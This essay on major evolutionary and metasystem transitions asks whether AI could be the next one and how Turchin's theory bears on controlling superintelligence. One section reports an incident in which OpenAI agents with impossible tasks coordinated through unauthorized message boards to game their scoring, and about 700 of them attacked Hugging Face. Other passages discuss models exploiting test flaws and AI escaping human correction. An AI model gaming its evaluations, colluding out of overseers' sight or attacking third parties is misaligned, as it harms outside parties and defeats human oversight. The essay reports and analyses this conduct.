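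The major-transitions theory explains why some groups become individuals and most do not, and why the same few conditions recur in genes, cells and insects. It explains much less about how animals came to perceive, learn and think, or why science developed. Szathmáry calls part of this gap a major outstanding issue. He uses the term "filial transitions" for new systems of variation and selection that arise inside an organism, and gives the nervous and immune systems as examples. Immune cells vary at random, and those that recognize an invader multiply. This is close to Turchin's view that each new level lets trial and error work on something that used to be fixed. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023) proposes five transitions in the architecture of nervous systems, defined by how each changed what could evolve next. These are a biological counterpart to Turchin's middle stages, based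 on brain structure, which biologists can compare directly.

Turchin finished his book 25 years before Maynard Smith and Szathmáry published theirs, but there is no sign that they used it. Their 1995 summary of their theory does not cite him. In his 2015 account of the people who opened up the field, Szathmáry names John Bonner, Leo Buss, Egbert Leigh and Eva Jablonka along with Maynard Smith and himself. This doesn't prove that they had never heard of Turchin, but their question came out of biology's long argument over selfish genes and group selection, in which he took no part. Heylighen and Campbell, by contrast, drew on Buss in 1995, and later members of the Brussels group treated the two theories as one.

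### Is human society a new individual?

West and colleagues classify humans among the species that have not made a major transition, because human groups fail both tests. For example, in 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on uninhabited Pitcairn Island with a small party of Polynesians. Within ten years, most of the men had killed one another, but by 1856 the group's descendants numbered nearly 200. People cut off from their society can start another one, which a liver cell cut off from its body cannot do, but they still come into conflict with one another.

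Szathmáry argues that human groups are too short-lived and loosely composed to be individuals in the way a beehive is, but that language made possible a new, negotiated division of labour and allowed unlimited cultural variation. Groups with different customs then compete, and unsuccessful groups copy successful ones. He also counts grandmothers as a rudimentary non-breeding caste, since they have stopped having children and help raise their daughters' children.

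The grandmother argument is his weakest, because nearly every grandmother has already reproduced, whereas a worker ant usually never does. His argument about culture is stronger, but it addresses only the second mark of a transition, so the first remains unmet. In 2023, *Human societal development* reported that since the mid-1990s some scientists have suggested that a transition to a new individual is under way in human society. Specialization has made modern people more dependent on society than foragers were, but not on one particular society. They can emigrate, whereas a cell that leaves its body usually dies.

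### Human metasystem transitions

Cadell Last, a researcher at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, tried to join the two theories in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (2015). Last treats "metasystem transition" and "major transition" as names for the same thing and finds three such transitions in human history. In each, a new source of energy and a new medium of information together made a larger organization possible.

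| New level | Main energy source | New medium | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | Hunted and cooked meat | Spoken language | Usually 100 to 250 people |
| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Farming | Writing | From 1,000 people to empires of up to 100 million |
| Nation states | Fossil fuels | Printing press | Whole continents |

Last contrasts the first row with the groups of great apes, which have at most about 50 members. He thought that the internet and renewable energy might support a fourth, global level. His scheme divides Turchin's single stage of culture into several levels, and his media correspond to the biologists' second mark. The scheme also includes energy, which is absent from Turchin's formulas.

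The match between energy and medium is loose, however. Gutenberg built his press in the mid-fifteenth century, some three hundred years before British industry came to depend on coal. Last says that writing ultimately stabilized the farming societies, but the Inca ruled one of the largest empires in the Americas without it, keeping their records on knotted cords. His scheme also leaves out the first mark. He acknowledges that kingdoms absorbed some peoples against their will, but he does not explain what keeps the absorbed parts from leaving. In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states, all of which carried on by themselves, as the organs of an animal could not.

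### Peter Turchin and the rise of states

Valentin Turchin's son Peter started as a biologist studying insect populations and later turned to the mathematical study of history. In *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), he asks why nearly everyone now lives in a large society organized as a state, when 10,000 years ago people lived in small groups of foragers. He calls this change a "Major Evolutionary Transition", as momentous as the appearance of multicellular life.

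Peter Turchin's explanation is cultural multilevel selection. As in Heylighen and Campbell's account, free riders do best within a group, but cooperative groups tend to replace the others. He thinks this happens mainly through war. Selection therefore acts in opposite directions at the two levels, which is the conflict missing from his father's theory. In the Manifesto, his father and Joslyn had insisted that integration could only be free. Peter Turchin's account of how it happened is much harsher. He says the same process produced both oppression within societies and institutions that improved people's lives.

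He tests the idea against Seshat, a databank on past societies that he and his colleagues have built up for more than a decade. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, highlights the finding that a single score combining the measures of social complexity captured 79 per cent of their variation across the book's 536 polities, or independent political units. So the measures tend to rise together, and societies can be placed on one scale with fair accuracy. This helps in comparing empires, but it doesn't show that a new individual had formed, just as children's height, weight and shoe size rise together without one forming.

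The data are also limited, because the evidence for the early history of most societies has many gaps. In 2021 Peter Turchin and his co-authors retracted a Seshat-based paper on religion and social complexity after critics showed that they had treated missing evidence of belief in moralizing gods as evidence that people did not believe in them.

States do not meet the biologists' conditions, and Peter Turchin's later work indicates why. In a 2026 article he defines a society as a collective of people engaged in sustained cooperation, and says that a state lasts only as long as it keeps its cohesion, particularly among its elites. On this definition, the members remain separate agents with reasons to take more than they give. The term "major transition" therefore fits the size of the change and the competition that drove it, but not a merging of people into one organism.

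Walter Scheidel, a historian of the premodern world at Stanford University, welcomes the book as a step toward a new kind of universal history. He says he is not judging its substance, and his essay appeared in *Cliodynamics*, a journal that Peter Turchin founded, so it is better evidence of how the book was received than of whether it is true. He finds that historians hardly read this kind of work. Among the 20 most recent citations of one of Turchin's earlier books, he found only one history paper, about Byzantium.

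Scheidel names one case that the book has trouble with, the Inca Empire, which also counts against Last. Peter Turchin has linked the growth of the largest empires to horses and cavalry, and the Inca had neither. Scheidel says pointing to their llamas does little to explain how they came to rule such a large and varied territory, and he thinks this is where the project most needs historians.

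## Proposals that AI is the next transition

Several biologists who study major transitions think the next one could involve artificial intelligence. They disagree about what would join with what, and some of their critics think nothing would. The debate comes down to three rival claims:

- People and AI systems are joining into a new kind of individual.
- AI systems are becoming evolving units of their own, without people.
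- AI is only a tool within human society.

Turchin's theory counts a change as a transition if a new controller has formed over units that used to be separate, while the biologists' theory requires that the parts can now reproduce only together. Importance is not enough under either theory. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* warns that the biologists' framework is not a list of especially important innovations. AI could therefore change human life more than the steam engine did without being a major transition.

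### A new store of information

*Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) starts from the second mark of a major transition, a new way of storing and passing on information. It places digital information in a series with RNA, DNA, language and culture. Computers copy digital information almost without error, and useful pieces spread faster than others. Programmers can combine pieces from any source, whereas most animals can mix their genes only with those of their own species. AI gives this information a means of acting on the world.

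They also say that the amount of digital information has reached a similar magnitude to the information in the biosphere. The two are comparable only if one leaves out nearly all the copies of each genome. *Man vs Wi-Fi*, a Macquarie University article about their work, puts the DNA on Earth at around 5.3 × 10^38 nucleotides. At two bits each, that is about 10^38 bytes, whereas all the world's computers then stored around 10^22 bytes.

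A large store of information is not a controller, and nothing has to reproduce as part of it. Gillings and his colleagues do describe a merger, which they compare to a symbiosis that could turn parasitic. Business Insider's *Digital progress is starting to look like evolution in nature* (2016) says this merger has passed "the point of no return" and that internet dating now influences who has children with whom. But a couple who met on a dating site can delete their accounts and still have children, so the site affected their reproduction but did not become part of it.

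### One individual made of a person and an AI

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute in Plön, Germany, has proposed a mechanism for a real merger of humans and AI. Rainey (2023), *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, begins with a problem common to all such transitions. Natural selection can improve the way groups reproduce only if they already reproduce, so it can't explain how group reproduction started.

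His answer is ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings supply what the groups lack. In a pond with scattered reeds, for example, a single bacterium might settle on each reed and its descendants form a floating mat, which eventually grows too heavy and sinks. Cells from another mat then colonize the empty reed. The mats differ from one another, die and leave descendants that resemble them, so selection can act on mats even though no cell has evolved a way to make mats reproduce.

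Rainey reports an experiment that imposed such a scaffold. Researchers put a green and a red strain of the same bacterium into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used them to start 60 new wells. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells with the most even mixture, both strains survived, because selection among wells had overcome selection within them. The experiment does not show that the two strains had begun to reproduce as a pair. Rainey relies for that on mathematical models in which the strains evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable after the scaffold is removed.

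Among people, the scaffold could be a law that requires everyone to own an AI device that learns from its user, and requires parents to copy its contents to the device they give their child. Each pair of person and device would have offspring that resemble it, and pairs that worked well together would leave more descendants. At first only the device would depend on the person, but the two would become more dependent on each other. Rainey suspects that copying from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria.

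He considers a merger among people alone very unlikely. He compares one society expanding at another's expense to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. The winning society grows, but it does not produce offspring societies the way a beehive produces new hives.

Rainey calls the transition between people and AI "imminently realizable". It would meet the biologists' test if people and devices eventually could not reproduce without each other, but his experiment suggests that is a long way off. Its 35 rounds took 70 days, while 35 human generations of 27 years each would take about 950 years, and few people would want an assistant based on decades-old software. The researchers also discarded half the groups in every round, which is far harsher selection than families face today.

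Model updates are another obstacle to people and AI evolving as a unit. Rainey says that people and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit if babies got their microbes only from their mothers and exchanged none afterwards. AI doesn't meet the equivalent condition, because a company can replace the model on millions of devices overnight. Personal records might still pass from parent to child, but the differences between families' models would disappear.

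In this scenario the state would be Turchin's controller because it enforces the copying. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups could alter what the devices pass on, to steer people toward those groups' goals. People would then be under a new level of control long before any new individual existed, and that control would look much like the totalitarianism Turchin opposed.

### People as mitochondria

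Rainey later developed the idea with Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they ask whether growing dependence could make humans and AI a new evolutionary unit. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people in such a unit could supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the information centre. Hochberg says there that the change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions.

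Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is less reassuring about who would be in charge. The complex cell formed when two microbes joined. One gave rise to the nucleus, which directs the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which has lost most of its genes. The theory does not guarantee that the lineage that starts a transition will end up in control, so people could end up in the mitochondrion's position. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that the parts often become simpler after a transition, which makes them easier to control. A merger would still pass both tests if it took away the creative freedom Turchin wanted to protect.

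In his article, Rainey distinguishes an AI that merely persists from one that people inherit. Today's large language models persist as companies retrain and update them, and they influence how people live and work, but no combination of person and model has offspring. Rainey therefore places them largely outside the theory, though he thinks they could create conditions in which selection acts on people and AI together.

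He suggests that a transition could also happen through companies, which compete but don't usually reproduce. If a company's routines, training and records were all in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site, recruit new staff and get a company much like the old one. The market would then select among these combinations of AI and staff, and companies would tend to keep the employees who followed the AI's routines.

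This is more plausible than the inherited device, because franchise restaurants already copy manuals, menus and training to thousands of sites. It would also pass Turchin's test, since a copied system that directs workers would control people who used to be separate. But employees can resign, and they have children without the firm's help. So companies might become evolving units of a sort, but their staff would still be replaceable and live most of their lives outside work.

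Even a true merger of humans and AI would not have to produce one mind, since an organism such as an oak can be an evolutionary individual without having a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human–AI unit would need further organization to be a cognitive individual as well as an evolutionary one. Turchin hoped that joining nervous systems would produce a single consciousness, but the biologists' theory does not support this.

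### AI that evolves by itself

Szathmáry has considered a transition without people. In April 2026, he, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels published an article on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They warn that such systems may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, where some of the work took place.

Szathmáry and his colleagues, in an abstract that appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, cite programs that search for better prompts and models, learning rules that improve themselves, and agents that deploy themselves. They call the possible result "Life 2.0". According to an article on the website Stuff, such systems could evolve quickly because a language model could predict which ability it needs and find code that supplies it, whereas living things mostly have to wait for a helpful mutation. Szathmáry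 and his colleagues want to restrict who can copy such systems, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and make sure deceptive systems don't do better than honest ones.

Rainey uses transmissible cancers as a precedent for new lineages. A tumour in dogs and another in Tasmanian devils each began in the body of one animal, and their cells now spread between animals as independent lineages. An AI system that escaped its makers and copied itself would similarly start a new line of descent. That would be momentous, but it would fail the biologists' test because no independent entities would have joined together. It would also fail Turchin's test, because competing programs have no controller over them. It could count as a major transition only by the looser criterion, as a new way of passing on information.

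Sceptics say that the comparison with evolution misleads because people decide which models survive. *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, by prior probability, cites Maarten Boudry's reply to Szathmáry and his colleagues, "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat". Selection in the wild favours animals that can look after themselves, whereas breeders choose which dogs have puppies, so dogs come to suit their breeders. AI companies likewise choose which models to develop further, and they presumably prefer models that customers like.

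Szathmáry and his colleagues accept that control of this kind makes evolvable AI less dangerous, but they point out that it could escape and go feral, as pigs have in many countries. Breeders also get the traits they select for, which may not be what they want. They chose flat faces for bulldogs, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe. Similarly, a company that keeps the models with the highest test scores may end up with models that exploit flaws in the tests.

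For now, AI models are more like maize than pigs, which can breed without people. Maize kernels stay on the cob inside a husk, so the plant hardly spreads unless people sow it. Models also need people to build the chips, supply the electricity and start the copies. Publishing a model lets anyone copy it, which makes it much harder to recall, but people still do the copying.

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes that major transitions have been rare over nearly four billion years. Their rarity is a good reason to demand strong evidence before adding another, and the phrase "may soon emerge" is a forecast.

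### AI as a tool

Rainey anticipates the objection that AI is just another tool. Hammers have also affected who survives and changed in design as people used them, and people have come to rely on them. He replies that a hammer can't learn and respond to its user as AI does, so dependence on AI can grow much faster.

The difference is real, but it doesn't lead to joint reproduction, which is what is missing. Dogs also learn and respond, they have lived with people for at least 14,000 years, and families often pass them on, yet people and dogs still reproduce separately.

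Rainey's proposal requires both dependence and inheritance, and present AI provides little of either. Cooking shows that dependence alone is not enough. In 1999 the nutritionist Corinna Koebnick and colleagues reported that about 30 per cent of the women under 45 in their German study, who ate mostly raw food, had few periods or none. Human reproduction therefore relies to some extent on cooking, but nobody counts a person and a stove as one organism, because a stove does not pass on its variations along with the person's.

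By the biologists' test, the claim that AI is a tool fits the evidence best. That claim does not rule out a metasystem transition, because toolmaking was Turchin's own main example of one. A person who directs twenty AI agents adds a level of human control over them.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* says that Rainey's latest article aims to clarify how people could recognize a transition. That is worth doing in advance, since *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* points out how hard it is to assess guesses about a higher level that does not exist yet or is only beginning to emerge. The following facts would help to settle each claim:

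| Claim | A new controller over separate units? | Parts that reproduce only together? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI form a new unit | Partly, where AI directs people's work | No | Children inherit their parents' AI, and people without one can rarely raise a family |
| AI systems form a unit without people | Not so far | No | AI systems obtain their own computers, decide which models to copy, and can no longer run or be copied separately |
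| AI is a tool | Yes, and the controller is a person | No | People can no longer replace the AI or do without it |

### A message board for 1,200 agents

Both tests can be applied to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, describes what happened next.

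Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and found that they could leave messages for one another on a system they shared. One agent asked for help, and within a few hours more than 50 were taking part. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

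The agents were clearly organized. They agreed on words for claiming a shared resource, pausing an operation and vetoing one. An agent called PHASEONE[big] sent out about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it directly or indirectly. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the rest.

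In *The Hermon Moment*, the physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum (2026) argues that this was more than coordination, and that the agents' messages produced a collective order that then constrained the agents. One agent, which had promised to take part in a risky experiment, wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective". It then asked for a delay, another agent reminded it of its promise, and it agreed to go ahead. Grinbaum compares the collective to a queue or a market, which exists only through what individuals do but still limits what each can do.

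Grinbaum also limits the claim, noting that the collective had porous boundaries, no single procedure for making decisions and no sovereign leader. Journalists soon wrote of a "swarm" and a "hive mind", and he thinks such words turn thousands of small exchanges into the story of one character. The comparison with a market supports his caution, since most people would not call its buyers and sellers a single being.

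Under the 1999 definition of a metasystem, a controller must control both the units' behaviour and their production. The message board partly controlled behaviour. Of the 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. But the agents sometimes conflicted, and the leading coordinator's share of assignments dropped from about 20 to about 5 per cent as others became active.

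The board had no control over the production of new agents, which arrived because OpenAI launched them. Many agents stopped at once around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. By that morning every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified was gone, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The remaining agents could not start replacements.

The agents' willingness to take risks is also weaker evidence of control than it seems. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. The cost of helping in Hamilton's rule was therefore close to zero, so even a slight inclination to help would have been enough.

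So this was coordination with the beginnings of control. It would be a metasystem only in Heylighen's looser sense, which requires no more than some constraint on how the units vary. It is unclear how typical the quoted exchanges were, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The biologists' test gives a clearer answer, because the agents did not reproduce and any of them could run without the others. Although many were copies of the same model, they may not have shared a common interest as cells in a clone do, because a company usually scores each run separately when it trains a model. Training on such scores would favour agents that used the others' discoveries over those that gave up their own chance of success, much as selection within a clump favours cheats.

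The group of agents itself left no descendants, so if anything was inherited, it was through the model. According to METR, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. If the runs that used the boards scored better, training would have strengthened the habit and passed it on to later versions of the model.

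## Whether the theory foresaw or hid the problem of controlling a superintelligence

For five days in July 2026, OpenAI's agents exercised some control over one another through their message board, while the people who had launched them had almost no control over what happened there. Turchin carefully defined the kind of control the agents had over one another, but he had no term for the kind the people lacked, which is the kind that matters most to those who worry about superintelligence.

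### Two meanings of control

Turchin uses "control" broadly to mean constraint. In a dialogue with an imaginary partner on Principia Cybernetica Web, from the second half of the 1990s, he says that a mother controls her child when she kisses it. A colonel commands his regiment, but his wife controls him, and so do whoever wrote the paper he is reading and the mosquitoes when he goes on holiday in Maine. Turchin wanted these examples to show that control need not be compulsion. But the mosquitoes are not in charge of the colonel, so control in this sense does not settle who can correct whom.

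People who fear losing control of AI usually mean the power to notice that a system is going wrong and then stop it or change its goals. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They list four requirements, partly taken from cybernetics:

- People can set goals and later change them.
- They have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
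- They have requisite variety, meaning enough different responses for the disturbances they face.
- The goals of the subsystems they rely on agree well enough with their own.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to shape the world. People can lose that ability even if no AI takes charge of anything, just as a farmer with a large harvest stays hungry if he can't cook.

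Control can increase in one sense while decreasing in the other. If an AI system began to direct what people did, it would form a new level above them, so there would be more control in Turchin's sense. This would count as progress if progress were measured by the number of levels, even though the people would have less control in the sense used by Chin and colleagues.

Nobody seems to have published a direct judgement on whether Turchin foresaw the problem of controlling a superintelligence. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, credits him with a concept very similar to the major transition, but this credit concerns only the concept. Turchin's own texts suggest that he saw the danger in a higher level made of people but dismissed it when the higher level was a machine.

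### What Turchin feared

At the end of *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin asked how people would experience the controller he expected to arise over their joined nervous systems. Each person's consciousness might continue as before, with the new controller above it as "something alien and not directly accessible", or the separate minds might merge into one. He thought merging was both more probable and more attractive, so he largely set aside the possibility of an alien controller.

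He took the manipulation of desires more seriously. People already influenced what others wanted, and he asked what would happen once scientists understood the brain in detail. Humanity might end up in a perfectly stable society of perfectly happy people, as in the novels of Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state conditions children to like the work it will give them and supplies adults with a drug for bad moods. Few citizens want to change the system, so the state has little need to stop them. Being able to correct a system does little good if the system decides what people want.

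Turchin answered by demanding guarantees that no control structure would be the highest "finally and irreversibly", so that a new level could always form over any system, however large. This demand, which he wrote around 1970, is the closest he came to today's concern with keeping AI correctable.

But the demand protects the future of evolution, not people's power to intervene. If a superintelligence ruled humanity and regularly designed a better successor to replace itself, no control structure would ever be final, so Turchin's condition would hold even though people had no say. An AI that always obeyed an elected council would satisfy people who want AI to remain correctable, but this arrangement would break Turchin's condition if nothing could ever form above the council.

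Turchin also didn't know how to provide the guarantee. He hoped that the desire for development could not die out, and suggested that the present generation might have a duty to perpetuate it. Yet making sure that all future people share one desire is a way of controlling what they want. A defender could answer that a desire for change is the safest one to make permanent because it leaves every other question open. Even so, he would have had to use the manipulation he feared to prevent its worst result.

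His advice to preserve variations, so that humanity can turn back, is more practical. He suggested "conscious parallelism" in solving social problems, which would mean trying several solutions at once instead of one everywhere. This is good advice about AI, because people can abandon a failed arrangement more easily if a working alternative already exists. But they also need the power to turn back, and keeping a record of the alternative does not give them that power.

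### Losing influence without a takeover

Turchin's fears resemble the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved only step by step and nobody seized power. People steer these systems explicitly, through means such as votes and laws, but the systems also serve people because they depend on people. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy, even if its constitution doesn't require it. As AI takes over more work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. The loss could become permanent even if no AI ever set out to cause it.

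Turchin also described how a society could become trapped without a battle, and he too worried that the loss would be irreversible. He compared the unchanging society to a gigantic clock in which people are the parts, and births replace those that wear out. That society still depends on its people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear one that runs on AI and no longer needs them, and so has less reason to keep them alive and working.

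This newer argument has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanism in two accounts of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that both assume AI will progress without interruption. That assumption is a forecast, as was Turchin's expectation that people would join their nervous systems, but events have supported the forecast about AI much more.

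### Wiener and Good on machines

Ten years before Turchin finished his book, Norbert Wiener raised the problem of controlling machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it and must therefore remain subject to them. He cited a draughts program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, was clearly better than the man who had programmed it.

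Wiener and Turchin agreed about how machines would advance. Wiener thought the brain would remain better than machines at some level for a long time, "even though this level may shift upwards and upwards". Turchin wrote that the boundary between creative and uncreative work was "steadily crawling upward". But Turchin expected each step to free people for better work, while Wiener warned that each step would take away people's understanding of how the machine reached its conclusions.

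Wiener's argument rests on feedback, the central idea of cybernetics. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles, yet they can't stand because the brain no longer receives signals about the position of their legs. In the same way, people may have a working off switch and still not learn in time that they should use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, so the difference in speed between machines and people that worried Wiener has become very large.

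Turchin's defenders could reply that people don't need to follow every step. Chin and colleagues note that losing control at a lower level doesn't have to mean losing it at a higher one. A factory owner who can't explain how his machines work can still decide how many bottles to make. This is a fair answer as long as reliable information reaches the owner, but Wiener argued that it may not.

Wiener also asked whether a machine's purpose would be the one people really wanted. If generals trained a machine on war games whose rules misjudged the national interest, it could win on points while destroying the country. He saw a contradiction in wanting a slave who was both intelligent and completely obedient, and he expected the same contradiction in machines. In his last chapter, Turchin discusses at length how people choose their goals, but not how a machine might acquire the wrong goals.

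I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, went further than Wiener. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. Science would then develop explosively, and "human scientists might have to take a back seat". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He saw that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

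I. J. Good thought there should eventually be only one superintelligent machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he wrote, the machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, which he called a possible route to world government. In Turchin's terms, this would be a metasystem transition that included no people. Turchin and Joslyn also predicted a world government, but theirs would grow out of human cultures. Good's preference for a single machine also conflicts with Turchin's advice to keep several solutions going in parallel, which was safer on this point.

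In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He stated the control problem in half a sentence and left its solution to the machine. Turchin never stated it for machines, though he asked more searching questions about what people would want after a higher controller had formed.

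### "Nothing human will be lost"

In the dialogue, Turchin's partner asks whether people might be a stepping stone to a "mineral" evolution, in which their artificial creatures eventually eliminate them. Turchin calls this extremely unlikely, less probable than some especially malicious bacterium or virus wiping people out. He argues that evolution builds on what it has already achieved, so it would make no sense to throw away billions of years of life and start again. He says the future belongs to combinations of people and machines that will be "more human beings than machines", and that "Nothing human will be lost".

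The argument doesn't support the conclusion. Companies trained large language models on what people had written, so the models build on human achievements instead of starting again from nothing, yet they include no human beings. Evolution also often keeps an achievement after the species that first had it dies out, and most species that have ever lived are extinct. In the same dialogue, Turchin says that humanity may destroy itself and that nothing guarantees constructive evolution. If so, the "essence" of evolution can't rule out a fatal invention either.

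His other premises lead toward the problem he dismissed. He ranked science as the highest level of control, and in the dialogue he says that formalized science no longer depends on the human brain and can run on machines. He adds that artificial minds may one day go beyond what people can do, and that science is already superhuman to some extent. These claims imply that the highest level of control might one day operate without people, but he did not draw this conclusion.

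Turchin's defenders have a good explanation in his view that science can't choose a goal. On that view, a machine could hold all of science and still want nothing, so people would continue to decide what it was for. But a machine can pursue a goal that nobody intended without having a will of its own. Good pointed out in 1962 that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody at the company had told them to.

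Defenders can also say that the merger Turchin predicted would remove the problem, because people would not need to control a machine that was part of them. But he expected only a minority to merge, and the "human plankton" left outside would face a superior intelligence they had no way to correct. That intelligence would consist partly of former people, which might make it kinder, but people have often ruled other people badly, as Turchin knew from living in the Soviet Union.

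Some later followers did worry about failures of control, but in human institutions. *Information-Energy Metasystem Model* combines Turchin's theory with another cybernetic theory and contains a proposal to restructure human controls because they have failed to "align" with global goals such as economic equality and a stable environment. Heylighen rejected the idea of a separate superintelligent machine, so he had little reason to ask who would control one.

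### Progress by definition

A second charge is that the theory makes a new level of control look good simply because it is new. In Principia Cybernetica's *Cybernetic Manifesto*, Turchin and Joslyn call integration an evolutionary necessity and warn that "all that does not develop perishes", which implies that pausing is fatal. Wiener, by contrast, rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better off they will be.

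The dialogue shows how this affected Turchin's treatment of people who disagreed. His partner says that ordinary mortal life suits him and would suit his grandchildren, and that he would prefer nobody to integrate. Turchin calls him a fundamentalist and groups him with those who want to curb science. He fairly points out that a ban would limit other people's freedom. But he tells anyone who refuses to integrate to "be prepared to accept the consequences", without considering that those consequences might give them a right to be consulted. By Turchin's standard in the dialogue, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might also count as a fundamentalist, because in September 2026 he called for slower AI development so that safety measures could catch up.

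Turchin did not think every new controller was an improvement. He condemned totalitarianism for destroying individual creativity, and his followers can object on the same grounds to a superintelligence that left people no room to create. This is a strong reply to the claim that he worshipped control, but a weaker objection to a superintelligence that was itself creative, because his highest good is a constructive contribution to evolution, and such a machine might contribute far more than people.

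### Do people move up as machines advance?

The third charge concerns Turchin's reassurance that machines take only uncreative work. Building a pyramid once required thousands of slaves, and calculating the positions of the planets required thousands of sums on paper. When machines do such work, he says, people move to whatever level is still creative, and when that becomes routine too, they move up again. He even foresaw machines that would design experiments themselves, following general recommendations from people.

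Developments in 2026 allow a partial test. In September Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous.

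The company used its own product to rate that product, so the figure is only a rough guide. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

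Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Progress only doubled, so either they overestimated their gains or much of the work they sped up had not been limiting progress.

METR also found that people still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. He also says the company removed a lot from the published report, which makes METR's work harder to check.

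So far, this fits Turchin's theory fairly well. People give the general instructions, and machines do more and more of the lower-level work. But the figures don't show that the pattern will last. Claude's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, whereas people need years to train for a new kind of work.

Mathematics shows a weakness in Turchin's definition of creativity. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. By Turchin's definition, a proof from accepted axioms isn't creative, however hard it was to find, because it stays within an existing system. A defender of the definition can therefore say that the model did only uncreative work. But the same rule excludes much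 of what human mathematicians publish, so very few people would be left at the creative level to which everyone was supposed to rise.

Events have also happened in a different order from the one Turchin expected. He thought people would first discover the system in an activity, then describe it in a completely formal language, and only then give it to a machine. It bothered him that this last step took so long. Under that order, people always understand the work they hand over. Language models instead learned from examples to write essays, summarize arguments and hold conversations, and nobody has a complete formal description of any of these activities. People are now handing over work whose system they never discovered, so they may lose sight of what happens below them, as Wiener warned.

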